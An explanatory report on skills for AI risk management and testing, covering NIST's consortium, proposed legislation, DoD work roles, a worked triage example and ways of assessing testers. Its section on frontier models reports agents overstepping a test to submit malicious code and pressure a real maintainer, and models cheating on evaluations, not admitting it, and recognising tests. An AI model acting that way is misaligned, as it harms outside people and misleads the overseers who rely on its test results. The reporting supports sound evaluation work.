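# Defining the skills needed for AI risk management and for testing AI systems

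## What did NIST ask for in 2023, and what came of it?

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could do harm and deciding what to do about it. Much of this work is testing. In November 2023, the US government set out to describe the skills AI risk management requires.

The agency in charge was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST develops methods of measurement and helps industry write technical standards. It is not a regulator, and following its AI guidance is voluntary. Its best-known AI guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern (set rules and responsibilities), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could hurt), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results).

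People in this field call the testing side TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. It covers all the work of finding out whether an AI system meets its specification and suits its intended use. Verification means checking a system against its stated requirements, while validation means checking that it does what its users need in the place where they use it. Suppose a hospital orders a model that flags likely pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the contract requires it to catch 95 of every 100 cases in an agreed set of images. Counting the catches on those images is verification. Validation involves watching the model at work in the emergency department. A model that met the contract's requirement would still fail validation if half its flags reached the doctor after the patient had gone home.

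A workforce framework is a shared vocabulary for describing a field's work. It breaks the work down into tasks, lists the knowledge and skills that the tasks need, and groups these into work roles or broader areas of competency. A work role is a set of tasks for which one person is responsible, and in a small company one job may combine several work roles. With a framework, a college, a recruiter and a job applicant can all use the same words for the same job. The US government already has one for cybersecurity.

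### The notice of November 2023

On 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden's executive order on AI, NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) in the Federal Register (88 FR 75276). In it, NIST invited companies, universities, non-profits and other agencies to join a consortium, sign a cooperative research agreement and contribute expertise, data, models or premises. NIST explained that the AI RMF offered an approach to assessing risk, but that applying it would require improvements in how people evaluate and validate AI systems.

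NIST gave the consortium nine tasks. Most concern methods and tools, such as benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, testing environments and ways to authenticate digital content. The seventh is to develop "guidance and criteria for AI workforce skills", including risk identification and management, TEVV, and domain-specific expertise. Earlier, the notice also lists workforce skills as one of 17 fields of expertise that members could offer.

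The notice does not define a skill, set a deadline for any of the nine tasks or indicate who would use the result. The only other mention of skills is in the fifth task, which covers methods, skills and practices for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and for privacy-preserving machine learning. The consortium could therefore have dealt with red-teamers' skills separately from everyone else's.

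The workforce task is briefly worded but involves a lot of work, because NIST asked for both guidance and criteria and did not say how they should differ. Guidance helps somebody do something. A document that advises a bank on what to look for in a model tester is guidance, and it can be useful even if it is fairly vague. A criterion is something that a person either meets or does not. "Understands statistical uncertainty" is too vague to be a criterion. "Given two models' scores on 200 questions, can work out whether the difference might be chance" comes much closer, since two assessors could watch the same candidate and agree on whether they had done it. Criteria are harder to write, and mistakes in them do more harm, because an employer who applies a bad criterion turns away good people or hires weak ones.

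The skills NIST named also differ greatly from one another. Risk management is largely judgement and organisation. It involves thinking of ways a system could hurt someone, ranking them, and making sure that a person with authority decides what to do. TEVV is technical, because a tester has to design a test, run it properly and know how far to trust the result. Domain expertise comes from outside AI. For example, a toxicologist who has never written code may be the only person on a team who can tell whether a chatbot's answer about a poison is dangerous or merely sounds dangerous.

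No single set of criteria could cover all of these skills. Many professions already have criteria for domain expertise, such as a medical licence, but still need a way to tell whether an expert can apply that knowledge to an AI system. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) has no comparable credential to build on.

### What the consortium did next

While NIST was still collecting letters of interest, it held a workshop for possible members. The slides from NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* list "Workforce" among eight things that the members might do together, but none of the four working groups proposed a few slides later is about the workforce.

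The consortium began work in early 2024. Its members, by then more than 290 organisations, first met in person that December at the University of Maryland. They had been working in five issue areas, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. They presented a voluntary template for reporting risk-management data, research on testing models for chemical and biological misuse, and an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse. None of the presentations appears to have covered skills.

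In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that had started alongside the consortium, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the consortium work on a measurement science for AI. By March 2026 NIST (2026) was planning a "re-envisioned" consortium and a revised AI RMF. NIST's overview of its AI work that month included no workforce framework, although it listed hackathons, office hours and training to help NIST's own staff use AI.

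On 29 May 2026 NIST announced a new version of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, called the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. It has six task groups and places more emphasis on innovation and adoption.

| When | How NIST divided up the consortium's work |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 (proposed) | Generative AI; synthetic content; evaluating AI capabilities; society and technology |
| December 2024 | Generative AI risk management; synthetic content; evaluations; red-teaming; model safety and security |
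| May 2026 | A draft standard for TEVV; annotation for AI risks and validity; evaluation and measurement methods; limitations of generative AI in intelligence analysis; documentation templates; chemical and biological security |

NIST drew up a list of groups three times and left workforce skills out each time. It gave no reason in any of these documents. The current groups have also had little time to produce anything. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" only that August.

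NIST still lists "Workforce skills" among the expertise it seeks from consortium members, on a membership page updated on 20 October 2026, but the listing doesn't commit anyone to producing anything. The list has shrunk from 17 fields to 11, losing AI safety, fairness, red-teaming and four others. It also uses "super intelligence" where the old list had "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) traces that change to a September 2026 executive order that directed agencies to swap the terms.

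It is harder to tell whether the task itself survives. The notice that relaunched the consortium, at 91 FR 32007, revised the scope of its research. The notice's abstract (NIST, 2026) describes that research in terms of measurement science and doesn't mention skills. A machine-written summary, PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), lists 13 focus areas for the consortium, from healthcare and energy to post-deployment monitoring, but not workforce skills. However, an automated summary can omit things, and a list of focus areas may not cover every task. NIST's announcement, FAQ and membership page neither repeat the workforce task nor withdraw it. Most likely, the task has lapsed without anyone formally cancelling it.

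A brief search in December 2026 turned up no consortium guidance or criteria on workforce skills. This is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for most public bodies, because the consortium does most of its work out of public view. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Members' amended agreement limits what they may say about the consortium to one fixed paragraph, unless NIST clears something longer, such as an op-ed. Only members receive the complete list of current activities. The consortium may have a draft on skills, but employers and teachers could not use it unless it was made public.

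NIST has produced much more on how to test AI systems than on the people who test them. In August 2026, it released a draft for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026). The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method for designing tests around a particular system's real-world risks and objectives. NIST is also preparing a "zero draft" on TEVV, which it will submit to a standards body as a proposal for a formal standard.

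Documents like these could inform a list of skills, since such a list has to start from a description of the work. They also suggest one reason criteria would be hard to write now. NIST's *Outline* for the TEVV standard puts specific testing methods in an appendix because they are so diverse and some are immature. It is difficult to certify that someone has mastered a method when its users have not yet agreed on how to do it properly.

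### The Workforce for AI Trust Act

Congress may yet give NIST the job by law. The *Workforce for AI Trust Act* (2026), H.R. 9334, was introduced in the House of Representatives on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee took it up on 25 June. The committee replaced the original text with a substitute from Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, added amendments from two other Democrats and reported the bill favourably to the House. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records voice votes for all three changes, so there is no tally of who was for and against.

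The substitute, Lofgren (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9334*, is the fullest version to go by, although the two later amendments may have altered some details. Under it NIST would have to:

- develop an AI workforce framework and update it periodically, with a common vocabulary for AI jobs and a description of the "tasks, knowledge, or skills" that AI work needs;
- keep the framework compatible with others, including the one for cybersecurity;
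- write guidelines on using it in education, training and workforce development;
- help the National Science Foundation (NSF) to choose universities for a federal AI scholarship programme, and help the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to match the framework to its own work on federal AI jobs.

A separate clause would have NIST support education for careers in helping organisations to "govern, map, measure, and manage" AI risk, explicitly including TEVV. Those verbs are the functions of the AI RMF, so the clause overlaps with much of the 2023 workforce task. Domain expertise is addressed less directly. The closest provision is for NSF fellowships of up to three years each, which would be open to graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from any discipline, including the social sciences and humanities, who study trustworthy AI.

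An earlier version of the bill, H.R. 9215, was introduced on 30 July 2024 and received a favourable voice vote in the same committee on 11 September, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *Workforce for AI Trust Act* (2024). FYI's *Workforce for AI Trust Act* (2024) counts six Democratic cosponsors and one Republican. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9215, the Workforce for AI Trust Act* lists twelve endorsers, including Google, IBM, OpenAI and the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, whose field includes staff selection. For the new bill, the committee's *H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act* lists two endorsers, the engineers' association IEEE-USA and the non-profit SeedAI.

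H.R. 9334 seems to have reached the same point as its predecessor. No record of a floor vote had been found by early December 2026, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Even if Lofgren's bill became law, NIST would have a lot of freedom. The bill requires NIST to publish the framework within a year of developing it, but sets no deadline for developing it and authorises no money for the work. The framework is to cover "artificial intelligence work" in general. Risk management and TEVV appear only in the clause on careers, so NIST could probably satisfy the law with a document that was mostly about the people who build AI systems. Because the bill says "tasks, knowledge, or skills", rather than "and skills", a list of tasks alone might be enough.

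The bill's text also includes no proficiency levels and no method for assessing people. In the terms of the 2023 notice, the bill would produce guidance, and it would produce criteria only if NIST decided to add them. Such a framework might list statistics as a skill testers need, but an employer would still have to guess whether that meant one undergraduate course or ten years of practice.

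## What must people who assess AI systems be able to do?

People who design jobs for a living usually answer a question like this by starting from the work. They call the procedure job analysis, and for AI assessment it has four steps:

1. List the tasks. Each should be something that a person starts and finishes, such as writing a test plan.
2. For each task, write down what the person has to know and what they have to be able to do.
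3. Group tasks that draw on the same knowledge into work roles.
4. Decide which roles one person can hold.

Listing tasks before skills matters because lists of skills tend to grow. If every skill has to trace back to a task, it is easier to remove the useless ones, and a task with no skills beside it shows that skills are missing from the list. *Designing a Competency-Based Assessment Strategy Aligned to the Job Analysis*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), similarly tells federal agencies to assess applicants on competencies that come from job analysis, "not credentials or self-reported experience".

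A developer may have all the skills a tester needs and still be the wrong person to test their own model, because they have a stake in the result and will probably miss the same problems they missed while building it.

### The Defense Department's two roles

The most specific official list comes from the US Defense Department (DoD), now also called the Department of War. Its *Cyber Workforce Framework* covers everyone who builds, runs or defends DoD computer systems. The framework has seven broad elements and 74 work roles, which DoD defines by the work a person performs rather than by job title. It builds on the original version of NICE, the civilian cybersecurity framework that NIST leads.

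One of the elements is for data and AI. April 2026 slides hosted by the defence association AFCEA (2026) show 11 roles in it, two of which are mainly about assessing AI systems. Role 672, the AI Test and Evaluation Specialist, carries out TEVV and reports the results to leadership. Role 733, the AI Risk and Ethics Specialist, assesses technical and societal risks and educates AI developers.

For each role, the DoD publishes core statements, which apply to everyone in the role, and additional statements, which apply only to some. The table draws on the DoD's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* and *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*.

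| | Role 672 (test and evaluation) | Role 733 (risk and ethics) |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks | 24 | 17 |
| Core knowledge | 30 | 23 |
| Core skills and abilities | 13 | 7 |
| Examples of core tasks | Write test plans; test against adversarial attacks; test how users interact with the system | Prioritise and reduce risks; assign responsibility for them; explain risk assessments to the people affected |
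| Hypothesis testing | Core task | Not included |
| Knowledge of TEVV tools | Core | Additional |
| Knowledge of the organisation's main business | Additional | Additional |

The two roles share 19 knowledge statements but only two tasks. The shared tasks are choosing ways to measure AI risks and keeping up with the department's ethical principles for AI. The two specialists should therefore know many of the same things but do mostly different work, so the overlap in knowledge alone doesn't show that one person could easily do both jobs.

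The most useful statement in role 672 is number 182, "Skill in determining an appropriate level of test rigor for a given system". A chatbot that reads out the canteen menu needs an afternoon of testing, while a system that helps a drone navigate around people needs far more. A tester who treats both alike will either waste months on the chatbot or miss a lethal fault in the drone system. Role 672 also includes building assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a particular use. The tester must tailor them to different readers, such as commanders and the officials who buy equipment.

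The lists have some odd gaps. Role 672 has a task called "Conduct hypothesis testing using statistical processes", but none of its knowledge statements is about statistics or probability, so, read literally, the list doesn't require a tester to know what a confidence interval is. Eight of the statements are general cybersecurity items that the department requires of every role, including the different kinds of cloud computing service, such as "platform as a service".

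DoD is also inconsistent about testing skills. It makes skill in testing AI a core requirement for the risk specialist, the tester and the specialist who builds AI systems, but it lists knowledge of testing tools and procedures as only an additional item for the risk specialist. Because builders and testers share the core testing skill, the lists alone can't separate the two roles, so an organisation also needs a rule about who may test what.

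Federal employers use these roles. A job advertisement on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, lists role 733 as the post's primary role, at an "Intermediate" level of proficiency.

### What the civilian lists cover

NIST's AI RMF gives more guidance on who should take part in an assessment than on what they should be able to do. Under "govern", it recommends training staff and partners in AI risk management so that they can carry out their duties. Under "map", organisations should define, assess and document how proficient the people operating an AI system need to be. Under "measure", they should involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, a separation that the Defense Department's lists don't require. They should also consult domain experts, users and affected communities as necessary. But the AI RMF doesn't break any of this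 work into tasks and skills, so a manager can't write a job description from it.

OPM published its AI competencies in July 2023, as the AI in Government Act of 2020 required. They cover AI work across the government and combine general competencies, such as problem solving, with technical ones. Their weakness is breadth, since a competency like problem solving applies to developers and accountants as well as testers. OPM's list does not set out the tasks of a tester or a risk manager, so it does not show which competencies matter most for each.

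NICE has had a competency area for AI security since 2024, which covers protecting AI systems from attack, keeping them contained and dealing with people who use AI maliciously. Some of NICE's older material also applies to assessing AI systems. For the role of assessing security controls, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists knowledge of "evaluation and validation principles and practices" and of risk management. But NICE is a cybersecurity framework, and a secure AI system can still give bad advice.

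None of these lists emphasizes domain expertise. The AI RMF comes closest by including domain experts in the assessment, but it does not specify what they should do.

### A worked example: sorting patients by urgency

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI assistant in its emergency department. A nurse enters the patient's symptoms and vital signs, and the assistant recommends how urgently a doctor should see them. The worst mistake is to put an emergency in the routine queue. Applying the method gives something like this:

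| Task | What it takes | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| List the ways the assistant could hurt a patient, and rank them | Risk assessment; knowledge of how the department runs | Risk manager, with the clinician |
| Define an emergency and a miss | Emergency medicine | Clinician |
| Get a decision on the highest acceptable miss rate | Knowing how often nurses miss emergencies now; access to someone with authority | Risk manager |
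| Choose the test cases and work out how many to use | Sampling and probability | Tester |
| Label each case without seeing the assistant's answer | Emergency medicine | Clinician |
| Run the test and report how certain the result is | Programming and statistics | Tester |
| Decide who can switch the assistant off, and when | Knowledge of the hospital's lines of responsibility | Risk manager |

For the ranking, the risk manager could multiply how undesirable each event is by how probable it is. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research suggested this method at a workshop in June 2024, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025). Wallach also warned that people tend to measure what is easy to measure. In the hospital, it is easy to measure how often the assistant agrees with the nurse, but that doesn't show how many emergencies both of them missed.

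Suppose the hospital will accept the assistant only if it can be 95% confident that the assistant misses fewer than 2% of emergencies. To find the sample size, the tester can consider an assistant with a true miss rate of exactly 2%, which is just too high to accept. It would catch any one emergency with probability 0.98, and *n* emergencies in a row with probability 0.98^*n*. That probability is 0.0503 for 148 emergencies and 0.0493 for 149. An assistant this bad would therefore have less than a 5% chance of catching all 149, and a worse one would have an even smaller chance. So the tester needs at least 149 emergencies, and the assistant must catch all of them, for the hospital to be 95% confident.

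All 149 cases have to be emergencies. If one arrival in 20 is an emergency, the tester will need records of about 2,980 arrivals to find them. The cases also need to be independent of each other and typical of the patients the assistant will see, so records from a children's hospital wouldn't be suitable for a department that mostly treats elderly people.

An assistant with a true miss rate of 1%, comfortably within the hospital's limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing this test. A test that allows one miss would need 236 emergencies and would raise that chance only to about 32%. The tester also has to choose the size in advance, because adding cases after a miss until the result looks better would invalidate the 95% confidence. Choosing "an appropriate level of test rigor" involves decisions like these, and it is hard to see how anyone could make them without statistics.

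But a tester can't use statistics to decide what counts as a miss. Suppose the assistant sends a man with chest pain to the routine queue, and he turns out to have indigestion. The assistant was right if an emergency means a patient who turned out to need treatment at once, but it missed one if an emergency means a patient whom a careful nurse would have sent straight in. If the second definition produced three misses among the 149 cases, the assistant would go from passing to failing even though its answers hadn't changed. A clinician has to choose the definition before the test, when nobody knows which choice will make the assistant look good.

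At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that developers of measures often leave out domain experts, which leads to misleading evaluations. He recommended involving these experts before anyone builds the tool, so that they can help define "success". Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University said that in medicine a good prediction doesn't always lead to a good decision. An AI assistant might rank every patient correctly and still help nobody if nurses have learned to ignore it.

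At a small hospital, one person could be both the risk manager and the tester if they know enough statistics. The hospital shouldn't let the vendor's developers do the testing. Neither the risk manager nor the tester can replace the clinician, however good they are with AI.

### What frontier models add

The hospital assistant acts only after a nurse enters a patient's details. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, often work as agents that take many steps on their own, and a test that goes wrong can hurt people outside it.

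This happened in July 2026 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with long experience of testing such models. Its staff were comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attempt a hacking challenge on them, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in ten of those runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

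The institute had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. Staff discovered it on 28 July through general security monitoring, because nobody had built monitoring for the test itself, and then contained it within about an hour.

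These capable people mostly lacked skills other than machine learning: checking that a task has a permitted solution, limiting what an agent can reach, watching a test as it runs and noticing when an old risk decision has expired. Role 672 covers some of these skills under assessing the "technical risks and limitations of planned tests". The closest match to the last skill is a task in role 733, repeating a risk assessment after a major change or unexpected behaviour, but the Defense Department lists that task only as an additional item. AISI tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it could resume most of its testing by 1 October.

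Even a well-contained test can produce a misleading score, because models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as using a shortcut that the task's rules forbid or were never meant to allow, such as searching online for the solution. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A tester who looks only at the pass rate would count a successful cheat as evidence of ability.

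Asking a model whether it cheated is not much help. Models didn't consistently admit to cheating when AISI asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about it either. So AISI's staff read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, by hand before publishing results on capabilities. They also built an AI monitor to find cheating across many runs. To estimate how much it missed, they compared its output with cases people had already identified. Transcripts can also reveal problems with a test. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that software bugs can make a task unsolvable, in which case a low score may reflect the test and not the model.

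Judging a model's behaviour is harder still when the model may have recognised the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that models could not reliably tell from real use, but still listed awareness of being evaluated as a limitation. According to AISI's summary of another of its experiments, an agent inside a closed test environment worked out which organisation was running it and identified one of the human operators.

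The July incident shows why this matters for interpretation. One could excuse Mythos 5 if it believed its targets were part of the simulation. In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into whether failures of alignment, meaning a model's reliability in acting as intended, had contributed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model's reasoning often included the claim that the people were simulated, but the justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They advise treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

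XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being tested. If two expert teams can study the same incident and disagree about why newer models behaved better, it would be unfair to expect a newly qualified tester to identify the cause correctly from a checklist.

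Frontier testing also needs domain experts to judge what a model's correct answer would change in practice. This is harder than marking answers, which is no longer their main job. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models already outperform experts with PhDs on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and on troubleshooting laboratory work. A biologist might notice that a model's excellent protocol solves a step that was never difficult, but not the one that stops most people. A security specialist must judge hacking challenges in a similar way, because real networks have defenders and many simulated ones don't. At the National Academies workshop, Narayanan suggested focusing on how far AI improves what malicious actors can do. To assess that, experts need to know how those people work without AI.

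### Will a list of skills last?

One objection to any fixed list of skills is that it will quickly go out of date. The Defense Department's lists give this objection some support. Neither role's statements mention language models or agents, although both include knowledge of how "DataOps, MLOps, and DevSecOps" (labels for ways of organising software and data work) fit together.

The usual reply is that tasks change more slowly than tools, which is largely true of the hospital. Someone will have to define what counts as a miss for the next assistant too, and the figure of 149 does not depend on how the assistant works. Statement 182, on test rigour, was in NICE's 2017 list for people who test ordinary computer systems, years before the Defense Department applied it to AI testers.

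This reply is weaker for frontier AI systems. Someone listing a software tester's tasks in 2017 would hardly have thought to include catching a model that cheats or working out whether it recognised the test. It would be sensible to keep the stable tasks in the main list and put methods and tools in an annex that experts can revise every few months. The periodic updates of the whole framework that H.R. 9334 would require may be too slow for these. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026) reports that a group of national institutes, including those of the US and UK, completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation in July 2026. The annex could draw on that guidance.

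AI is also taking over some of the tasks. After four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet during tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, more than any team of people could have read. AISI has released a tool that keeps a test running only where the results are not yet precise enough. Testers will probably spend less and less time writing and running test code and doing the first reading of the results.

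The tasks that seem most likely to remain for people are choosing what counts as a failure, deciding how much risk is acceptable, and stopping a test or deployment when it goes wrong. These depend on authority and responsibility as much as on skill, so a more capable model doesn't eliminate them. Verifying automated checks will matter more than it does now. To find out what a monitor misses, people have to read some transcripts themselves, and they are unlikely to do this well if they have left all earlier transcripts to the monitor.

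## How can an employer tell whether someone has these skills?

To turn a listed skill into a criterion, an employer has to add a level, a form of evidence and a pass mark. For example, a criterion based on the Defense Department's statement about choosing how rigorous a test should be might require a candidate to work without supervision (the level) and write test plans for five systems (the evidence). Two assessors would have to accept the sample size and the reasons for it in at least four of the plans (the pass mark). Letting a supervisor help, or accepting three good plans, would change who gets the job.

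### What levels measure

The Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA), an international framework for technology jobs, has seven levels of responsibility: (1) follow, (2) assist, (3) apply, (4) enable, (5) ensure and advise, (6) initiate and influence, and (7) set strategy. People at level 1 do routine tasks under close supervision. People at level 4 work autonomously under general direction and may supervise others, and people at level 7 are accountable for the whole organisation.

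CWA 18398, a European workshop agreement of 2026, describes AI jobs from data analyst to chief AI officer. SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* gives each job a range of SFIA levels. The AI risk manager and the AI safety specialist both start at level 3, as does the AI quality and evaluation specialist, whose work changes like this:

| SFIA level | What the AI quality and evaluation specialist does |
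|---|---|
| 3 | Runs evaluations, records the results and reports problems |
| 4 | Plans tests as well as running them, and analyses the evidence |
| 5 | Leads evaluation across several projects; advises on methods and on whether to accept a system |
| 6 | Sets the organisation's approach to evaluation and its quality standards |

The hospital that had to work out a sample of 149 emergencies needs someone at level 4. A person at level 3 could run the test once someone else had designed it. SFIA calls the mapping a starting point and warns that its levels are not equivalent to those of the European e-Competence Framework, so employers shouldn't copy a level number from one framework to the other.

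SFIA levels measure how much responsibility a person has, not how accurate their work is. In SFIA's own example, a level 4 engineer sets up monitoring for a model, while a level 5 governance lead makes sure such monitoring is compulsory. Someone could do the level 5 job well and be bad at statistics. An employer can use the level to decide how demanding an assessment should be, but still has to assess the candidate.

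### Degrees, experience and licences

A statistics degree is decent evidence that someone has learned to calculate a confidence interval, but weaker evidence that they would notice one missing from a 60-page report. Few degrees cover the whole job. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reports on a May 2025 conference about AI assurance (assessing a system so that others can justifiably trust it), where the governance specialist Cari Miller said "There's no university course for this". Gareth James of the accountancy firm EY argued there that assessors should have both used AI systems and helped to build them. A CV can show that kind of experience, but not how well the person did the work.

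A professional licence, the obvious evidence of domain expertise, doesn't ensure that experts will judge AI responses alike. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they disagreed because they had coherent but incompatible approaches, such as putting safety first or keeping the patient engaged, and not because they were careless.

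Three raters are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. But the result should worry anyone who plans to hire one licensed clinician and treat their labels as correct. The hospital would learn more by giving two clinicians the same ten cases and asking them to explain their answers.

### Exams and certificates

Exams are cheap, and every candidate faces the same standard. The table covers four certificates. Its sources are the *AIGP candidate handbook* (2024 copy) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals; *How to get AAIA certified* and *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* from ISACA, whose members include IT auditors; *CT-AI Version 2.0* and *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI)* from ISTQB, which certifies software testers; and a page from the engineers' association IEEE.

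| Certificate | Who can take it | What the exam covers | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP (IAPP) | Anyone | AI governance | 100 questions, of which 85 count; the pass mark is 300 on a scale from 100 to 500 |
| AAIA (ISACA) | Certified Information Systems Auditors and holders of listed audit or accounting qualifications | AI governance and risk (33%), AI operations (46%), auditing tools and techniques (21%) | 90 questions |
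| CT-AI 2.0 (ISTQB) | Holders of ISTQB's Foundation certificate | Machine learning; testing data, models and generative AI | 40 multiple-choice questions in an hour; 29 of 44 points to pass |
| CertifAIEd (IEEE) | Aimed at people who have used AI at work for a year or more | Transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias | Training, then an exam |

CT-AI is the closest of these to TEVV. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI tests need statistics, how to check labels and how red-teaming works. An accredited course takes at least 19.5 hours and includes hands-on exercises, such as exploring a language model's weaknesses. But the exam doesn't cover the hands-on objectives, and ISTQB allows candidates to study on their own, so somebody could pass without ever having tested a model.

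The AAIA certificate is more about auditing an organisation. Testing techniques are one of seven topics under AI operations, and sampling is part of one of the five topics under auditing tools. An employer could reasonably ask for the certificate from someone who will check whether a bank follows its own AI policy, but it is little evidence that they could design the hospital's test.

### Checking the auditor's employer

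A company that buys an audit rarely gets to interview the auditors, so it has to rely on someone having checked the firm that employs them. In July 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for firms that certify AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies and processes an organisation uses to handle AI. Under the standard, each auditor must have:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
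- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, in the last five years, with supervision from a more experienced auditor.

A team leader needs experience of every stage of at least three audits, supervised by someone who has done three audits of AI management systems. Few people could have met that condition in 2025, so ISO accepts audits of information security systems instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

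These rules are precise, but they mostly specify lengths of time. ISO also lists what auditors must know, including AI law, risk assessment and bias, but it lets each certification firm decide how deep that knowledge must be, so there is no common pass mark. ISO sensibly separates what every auditor must know from what team members can know between them.

The certificate also covers the organisation's processes, not its product. A vendor with good processes for testing its models and handling complaints could earn one and still sell an assistant that misses 5% of emergencies.

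Accreditation adds a check on the certification firm. The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems. Accreditation can give a buyer some confidence that a firm chooses its auditors properly, but not that the particular auditors it sends are competent.

### A test with 20 planted flaws

In a work-sample test, a candidate does a realistic piece of the job and assessors score the result. Suppose an employer plants 20 flaws in an evaluation report. One flaw might be test cases that the developer had also used for training, and another might be a conclusion about all patients drawn from a test on adults only. If the pass mark is 60%, a candidate who finds 14 of the flaws passes with 70%.

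It looks like a pass, but 20 flaws leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson formula, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the score (0.7), *n* is the number of flaws (20) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the candidate's true rate could easily be below 60%. Someone who finds only half of such flaws in the long run would still find 12 or more, and pass, about one time in four.

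Using more flaws works better than requiring a score of 17 out of 20, the lowest score whose whole interval is above 60%. A candidate with a true rate of 70% would reach 17 only 11% of the time. With 100 flaws, a candidate who finds 70 has an interval from about 60.4% to 78.1%, which is entirely above 60%. The employer should spread the flaws over several reports, because flaws in one report aren't independent. For example, a candidate might miss four of them because they don't understand sampling. Since a test with 100 flaws is a lot to ask of every applicant, it may be enough to give a second report only to those near the pass mark.

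**False alarms.** A candidate who marks every paragraph as faulty will find all 20 flaws. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, acknowledges that this method doesn't measure false alarms. *EduPanel* (2026) used a design that does, in which twelve experts checked an AI's scores for teaching videos, including 26 planted errors and 80 correct scores. If our employer included 80 sound passages, a candidate who flagged 14 flaws and four sound passages would be right 14 times out of 18. Colleagues would soon ignore someone who flagged 14 flaws and 40 sound passages, because only 14 of their 54 warnings would be right.

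A written answer key should help scorers agree, and a second scorer will show where the key is ambiguous. Suppose the candidate writes "the test set looks too easy" when the planted flaw is that the test set overlaps with the training data. Some scorers would give credit for that and others wouldn't. If two scorers disagree about three of the 14 finds, the score could be from 55% to 70%, on either side of the pass mark. Experts often disagree about flaws. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers judged whether analyses had major methodological errors, and their average agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect. The correction matters because two scorers who each gave credit at random 70% of the time would still agree on 58% of answers (0.7² + 0.3²).

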